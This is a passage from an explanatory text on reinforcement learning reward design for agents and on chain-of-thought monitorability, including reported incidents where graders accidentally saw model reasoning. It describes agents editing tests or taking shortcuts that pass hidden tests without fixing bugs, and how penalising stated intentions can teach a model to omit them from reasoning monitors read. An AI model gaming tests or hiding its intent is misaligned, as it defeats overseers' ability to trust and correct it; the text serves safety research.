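$$\frac{L - n}{T - L}$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of turns. With a threshold of 40 and a maximum of 80, a success in 60 turns earns 0.5. A success in 80 turns earns 0, the same as a quick failure, so a success never scores below a failure that stayed under the threshold. But when every attempt fails, the short failures score highest and the agent learns to give up sooner. Charging the penalty only to correct attempts, as *K2-Horizon* does for search, avoids this.

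### A limit with a price that adjusts itself

The right size for a penalty is hard to guess. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer specify a limit instead, and adjusts the penalty until the model respects it. Let $J_R$ be the average task reward, $J_C$ the average of some cost, and $d$ the highest acceptable average cost. The aim is to maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C$ at or below $d$. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to turn this into a single objective:

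$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's policy, and $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha (\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

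where $\hat{J}_C$ is the measured average cost and $\alpha$ sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model is below it, but it never becomes negative.

Take a project in which a few bug fixes require changes to the existing tests, so making the test files read-only would block some correct fixes. The developer decides that the agent may edit tests in at most 5% of attempts. An attempt costs 1 if it edits them and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 5$ and a starting price of 0:

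| Share of attempts that edit tests | Change in price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 × 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 5 × 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 5 × −0.02 | 1.4 |

With a fixed penalty of 0.2, editing the tests could still have increased the reward, whereas this penalty keeps rising until the edits become rare. Once it passes 1, a successful fix that edits the tests scores less than a failed attempt that leaves them alone, so the limit takes priority over the outcome for those attempts. The limit also applies only on average, so one attempt in twenty may still edit the tests. If even one violation is unacceptable, the developer has to block the action.

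GRPO needs a further change for the penalty weight $\lambda$ to have an effect. In a group where every attempt succeeds and half edit the tests, the rewards are 1 and $1 - \lambda$. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 10. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains instruction-following robots, normalises the task reward and the penalty separately, then multiplies the normalised penalty by $\lambda$. In the example, the advantages become $+\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. *SafeDojo* takes the idea from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

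An adjustable penalty isn't always better than a simple rule. Lamb and colleagues compared several ways to keep agents within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or turns, using models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Two of their methods learned a separate penalty weight for each budget, because a single shared limit lets a model exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. One of these two also penalised the size of the overrun, and it came closest on average to the best result at each budget. A smooth penalty that started at the budget limit had the highest success rate at more budgets than any other method. A flat reward of −1 for any overrun, even on a solved task, generally gave the best compliance. They used one seed for each setting, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

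### Matching the design to the failure

| Design | Failure it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block in the environment | The agent does something the task never requires | The agent later works without the block |
| Added bonus | The agent never tries a necessary step, such as calling a tool | It collects the bonus without finishing |
| Gated bonus | The agent gets right results in a poor way | It learns nothing more where every attempt fails |
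| Process score as a fallback | Every attempt at many tasks fails | The judge is least reliable on hard tasks |
| Decaying weight | The agent needs guidance early in training | Habits outlast the reward |
| Checkable milestone | Long attempts fail after real progress | The list favours one route |
| Fixed penalty | The agent overuses an action that is sometimes needed | The penalty is too small, or it rewards giving up |
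| Lagrange multiplier | A cost exceeds a known acceptable average | The limit can outrank the outcome |

### Deciding whether the bug-repair agent needs a constraint

Suppose outcome-only training has brought the agent to a 48% success rate, and the developer is considering a process reward. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Each has a warning sign, and a developer who sees it should stop and address the problem it reveals.

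1. Keep an evaluation that training never uses, such as bugs from other projects with their own hidden tests. If it includes a judge model, that model should differ from the one that gives the reward. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) rewards with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluates with Claude Opus 4.6, although two models from one company may share biases. The developer should stop if the reward rises and the evaluation doesn't, because the tests used for the reward then need repair before anything else.

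2. Log every reward term separately. In Sun and colleagues' failed run, the total reward rose throughout while the outcome reward fell, and a single curve would have looked like success. A falling outcome term is the sign to halt the run.

3. Read attempts, including successful ones. Perhaps the agent submits without running the project's tests in 30% of them. If many failures come from crashed servers or missing software instead, the developer should fix the environment and measure again.

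4. Measure success by difficulty. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for the exact words. A model that started at about 3.5% learned it after 40 steps without progress, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. Bugs that the agent never fixes call for easier tasks, partly solved starting points or a denser score. If success is still rising at every level of difficulty, the developer should let the run continue and add nothing.

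5. Name the failure so that a program can count it, and check that it matters. If attempts that run the tests succeed 55% of the time and the others 32%, skipping the tests looks harmful. The agent may just skip them on harder bugs, so the comparison should be between attempts at the same bug. If the difference disappears there, the habit isn't what causes the failures and needs no reward.

6. Try the least intrusive remedy. The software around the agent can refuse a submission until the agent has run the tests since its last edit, which leaves the reward alone. If the agent then runs them and ignores the results, a small gated bonus for rerunning a failed test after a relevant edit is a reasonable next attempt. The developer should stop at the first remedy that works.

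7. Compare the remedy with an outcome-only run that has the same computing budget, over several seeds. Suppose three outcome-only runs reach 46%, 49% and 51%, and three runs with the bonus reach 50%, 51% and 53%. The averages differ by 2.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7, so chance could easily explain it. A gap this small is a sign to run more seeds or drop the bonus, and not to raise its weight.

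8. Remove the constraint and continue training. If the agent keeps running the tests and its success rate holds, the constraint has done its work and can go. If the old failure returns, the developer should restore it. Some of the video-editing agent's habits outlasted its process reward, so the outcome-only runs remain a useful comparison for side effects that removal doesn't undo.

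## Should the model's written reasoning be rewarded or penalised?

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The bug-repair agent's attempts therefore include this chain of thought (CoT) as well as commands and edits, and a developer could reward or penalise it like any other step. But developers also use the CoT as evidence, since it may show that the agent misread the bug report or plans to get past the tests without fixing anything.

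OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another model, to predict properties of an agent's behaviour. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

Running the tests is useful whatever the agent's motive, but its written reasoning is useful to an overseer only while it reflects what the model is doing. Training that reasoning to look good can make it less accurate. OpenAI said in March 2025 that training reasoning to meet specific criteria doesn't remove all misbehaviour and can make the text less reliable evidence of a model's intent (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*). In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring models through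 their reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and ask developers of the most advanced models to consider how their decisions affect it.

### Rewards that agree, conflict or don't interact

One way to predict what a reward will do to the reasoning is to split it into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(y) + R_{\text{text}}(z)$$

Here $y$ is the final output and $z$ is the reasoning text. The output reward shapes the model's thinking, because the model has to do whatever work leads to a good result, while the text reward shapes only the words. In this framework, the question is whether words that earn a high text reward can still describe the thinking that earns a high output reward.

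If a developer rewards reasoning written in capital letters, that reward is independent of the reward for the outcome. The model can describe any plan in capitals, including a bad one, so an overseer loses no information. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is roughly of this kind.

A penalty on reasoning can conflict with the outcome reward. Suppose the hidden tests have a weakness that lets the agent pass with a shortcut that leaves the bug in place. Passing earns 1, and a judge subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning states an intention to take the shortcut. An attempt that takes the shortcut then scores highest if its reasoning doesn't mention it. The penalty may not even discourage the shortcut. If two of eight attempts announce the shortcut and take it, and the other six fail without using it, the two score 0.5 and the six score 0. GRPO gives each shortcut attempt an advantage of about +1.73,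 exactly as it would with no penalty. A penalty larger than 1 would make those two attempts less likely, but it would still depend on what the agent wrote rather than what it did. Repairing the tests so that the shortcut earns nothing removes the conflict.

The two parts agree when good text requires good work. A reward for sound steps in a derivation is the usual example.

Researchers tested these predictions in two small environments, one about code and one about tracking coin flips. Monitorability dropped when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or agreed. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments rewarded or penalised the reasoning and found no drop in monitorability. The framework assumes that the reasoning starts out as a fair account of the model's work, and it applies best to tasks that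 a model can't do without writing out the steps.

The same text reward can belong in different categories on different tasks. For example, a 200-word limit doesn't interfere with a calculation that takes two lines, but it conflicts with getting the answer when the calculation takes forty.

### Checking a step and penalising an intention

Most of the process rewards for mathematics in earlier sections check whether a step is valid. The judge can tell from the text alone whether a line such as "so $x = 4$" follows from the previous line. To improve its score, the model has to write a correct step, which usually helps it reach the right answer.

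A sentence such as "I'll skip the failing test" reports a plan. The judge can penalise the sentence, but the reward for skipping the test may be unchanged. The sentence also shows the developer that the tests have a weakness.

A judge that grades reasoning steps may also penalise honest guesses, dead ends and expressions of doubt, as some process reward models did with the data-analysis agent's correctable errors. If the judge reads the model's private reasoning, the model learns to leave these out. A developer worried about right answers reached through wrong reasoning can avoid some of this by asking for a full derivation in the answer and grading that, but not the reasoning before it. The judge in the video-editing experiment also didn't see the agent's private reasoning.

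### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a limited amount of accidental grading of reasoning had affected released models. The announcement, which co-founder Greg Brockman (2026) shared, states the company's policy: "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL".

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. During part of the training of models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the language models that scored attempts had access to the reasoning as well as the result. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past training runs.

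OpenAI checked for damage in three ways:

1. It compared the scores of graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different instructions.
2. It tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
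3. It ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change various properties of reasoning. All but one of them involved more graded samples than any of the released models, and the amounts tested weren't enough to change those properties.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these checks to detect. Redwood suggests that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a change in 1% of scores. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If training involved ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the number of tokens under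 pressure could be as high as

$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^9$$

That is 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the question have used. Different properties of reasoning may also change at different speeds. OpenAI's experiments covered properties such as how confident the text sounds, but Redwood worries more about whether a model still mentions a troubling goal in the rare cases where it has one. The reviewer put the chance that the grading suppressed such mentions at about 3%. Even if it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but OpenAI could have lost early evidence that something was wrong.

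How convincing the analysis is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but it kept the scale of its training secret and didn't share the evidence for some of its claims. Redwood found the case reasonable for a reader who assumes the missing facts are favourable, and "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes that OpenAI reported selectively.

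### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar error. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computed the reward could see the reasoning, and in some cases so could learned preference models. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

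Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely. In one reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and performance didn't suffer, so the model wasn't relying on meanings that only it could read. The test covers only mathematics and can't show whether the reasoning leaves something out.

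Anthropic had already adopted a policy against such training. In a December 2025 revision to its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. In the 2026 update, it also described a deliberate exception, in which it fine-tuned on some older transcripts that had been selected by filters with access to the reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. The post also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI's disclosure came later, which suggests that these errors are hard to see from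 outside.

Redwood thinks that reading the exact input to the reward for 100 random samples would probably have exposed the error that affected 8% of episodes. The chance that 100 random episodes include none of the affected ones is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. If an error affects only 0.01% of episodes, the chance of missing it is about 99%, so a developer needs an automatic check. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in recorded attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.

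In the same update, Anthropic describes training against bad behaviour without grading what the model says about it. After early internal use, it added environments that penalise actions such as destructive clean-up and taking access the task didn't need. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, so they don't reward the model for finding a less visible way of doing the same thing. This is an unusual case where leaving out the outcome reward makes a process penalty safer.

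### The case for leaving reasoning alone

The argument for neither rewarding nor penalising the written reasoning is that rewarding only the result already favours whatever thinking helps the model achieve it. The model also isn't penalised for writing that thinking down. OpenAI compares this to a person's freedom to think privately. It examined two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and didn't fall materially afterwards. Two runs from one company are limited evidence, and OpenAI cautions that much larger runs could behave differently.

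Nobody knows how much optimisation pressure on the reasoning is safe. A developer can measure whether a process reward lowers the success rate, but averages may not reveal that the reasoning has lost rare and important admissions. Losing them would also weaken one of the tools for finding other harms. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI therefore recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of models like its own, but hoped that later research would find a safe way to apply it.

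Most training recipes reward or penalise the written reasoning in some way. Many developers penalise long reasoning, and DeepSeek rewarded reasoning that stayed in one language. Policies against grading "misaligned reasoning" apply to what the text reveals, and they still allow rewards for its form.

Even when the reasoning isn't graded directly, training on outputs can spill over into it, and a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's transcripts may inherit that model's habits. Anthropic traces its own chain of such transcripts back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that spillover explains more of the limits of Claude's written reasoning than the accidents do. Anthropic doesn't treat monitoring the reasoning as a generally reliable way to detect harmful intent.

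### The case for some pressure

Even if training neither rewards nor penalises the reasoning text, the reasoning may become less useful to overseers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied monitorability indirectly, by measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that, in its tests of unreleased models, several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In June, Anthropic described the reasoning of Claude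 Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

Outcome-only training also doesn't reward a model for writing reasoning that is useful to a reader. In the puzzle experiments by Yu and colleagues, the written reasoning often had little influence on the answer after this kind of training. Rewarding readable or informative text could correct this.

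Length is a harder case because long reasoning costs money and time, but OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured what a length penalty does to the open model GPT-OSS-120B in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They gated the penalty on correctness, which protects the outcome. A language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person can follow it). The final score is the geometric mean of the two, so reasoning with 1 for coverage and 4 for legibility scores 2.

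The penalty lowered the score on all three sets of questions. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model again with a reward for informative reasoning. Take $n$ attempts at the same problem, and let $p_{ik}$ be the model's probability of writing the output of attempt $i$ after the reasoning from attempt $k$. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of $p_{i1}, \dots, p_{in}$. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of three other attempts. The average is 0.35, and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If all four pieces of reasoning make the answer equally likely, the reward is zero. A further constraint limits changes in which outputs follow from given reasoning, so that the words keep their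 usual meaning.

| Questions | Score before the length penalty | Score after it | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The losses are small on a four-point scale, and a high rating from a language model doesn't prove that the text is a true account. But besides improving ratings, the reward helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks in models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded.

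This is much safer than penalising the model for stated intentions. The reward doesn't use a list of forbidden thoughts or a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. After accounting for length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning on the science questions.

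A developer can also get more evidence from a model's reasoning without training on it. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power per answer. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, also helped with monitoring, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply.
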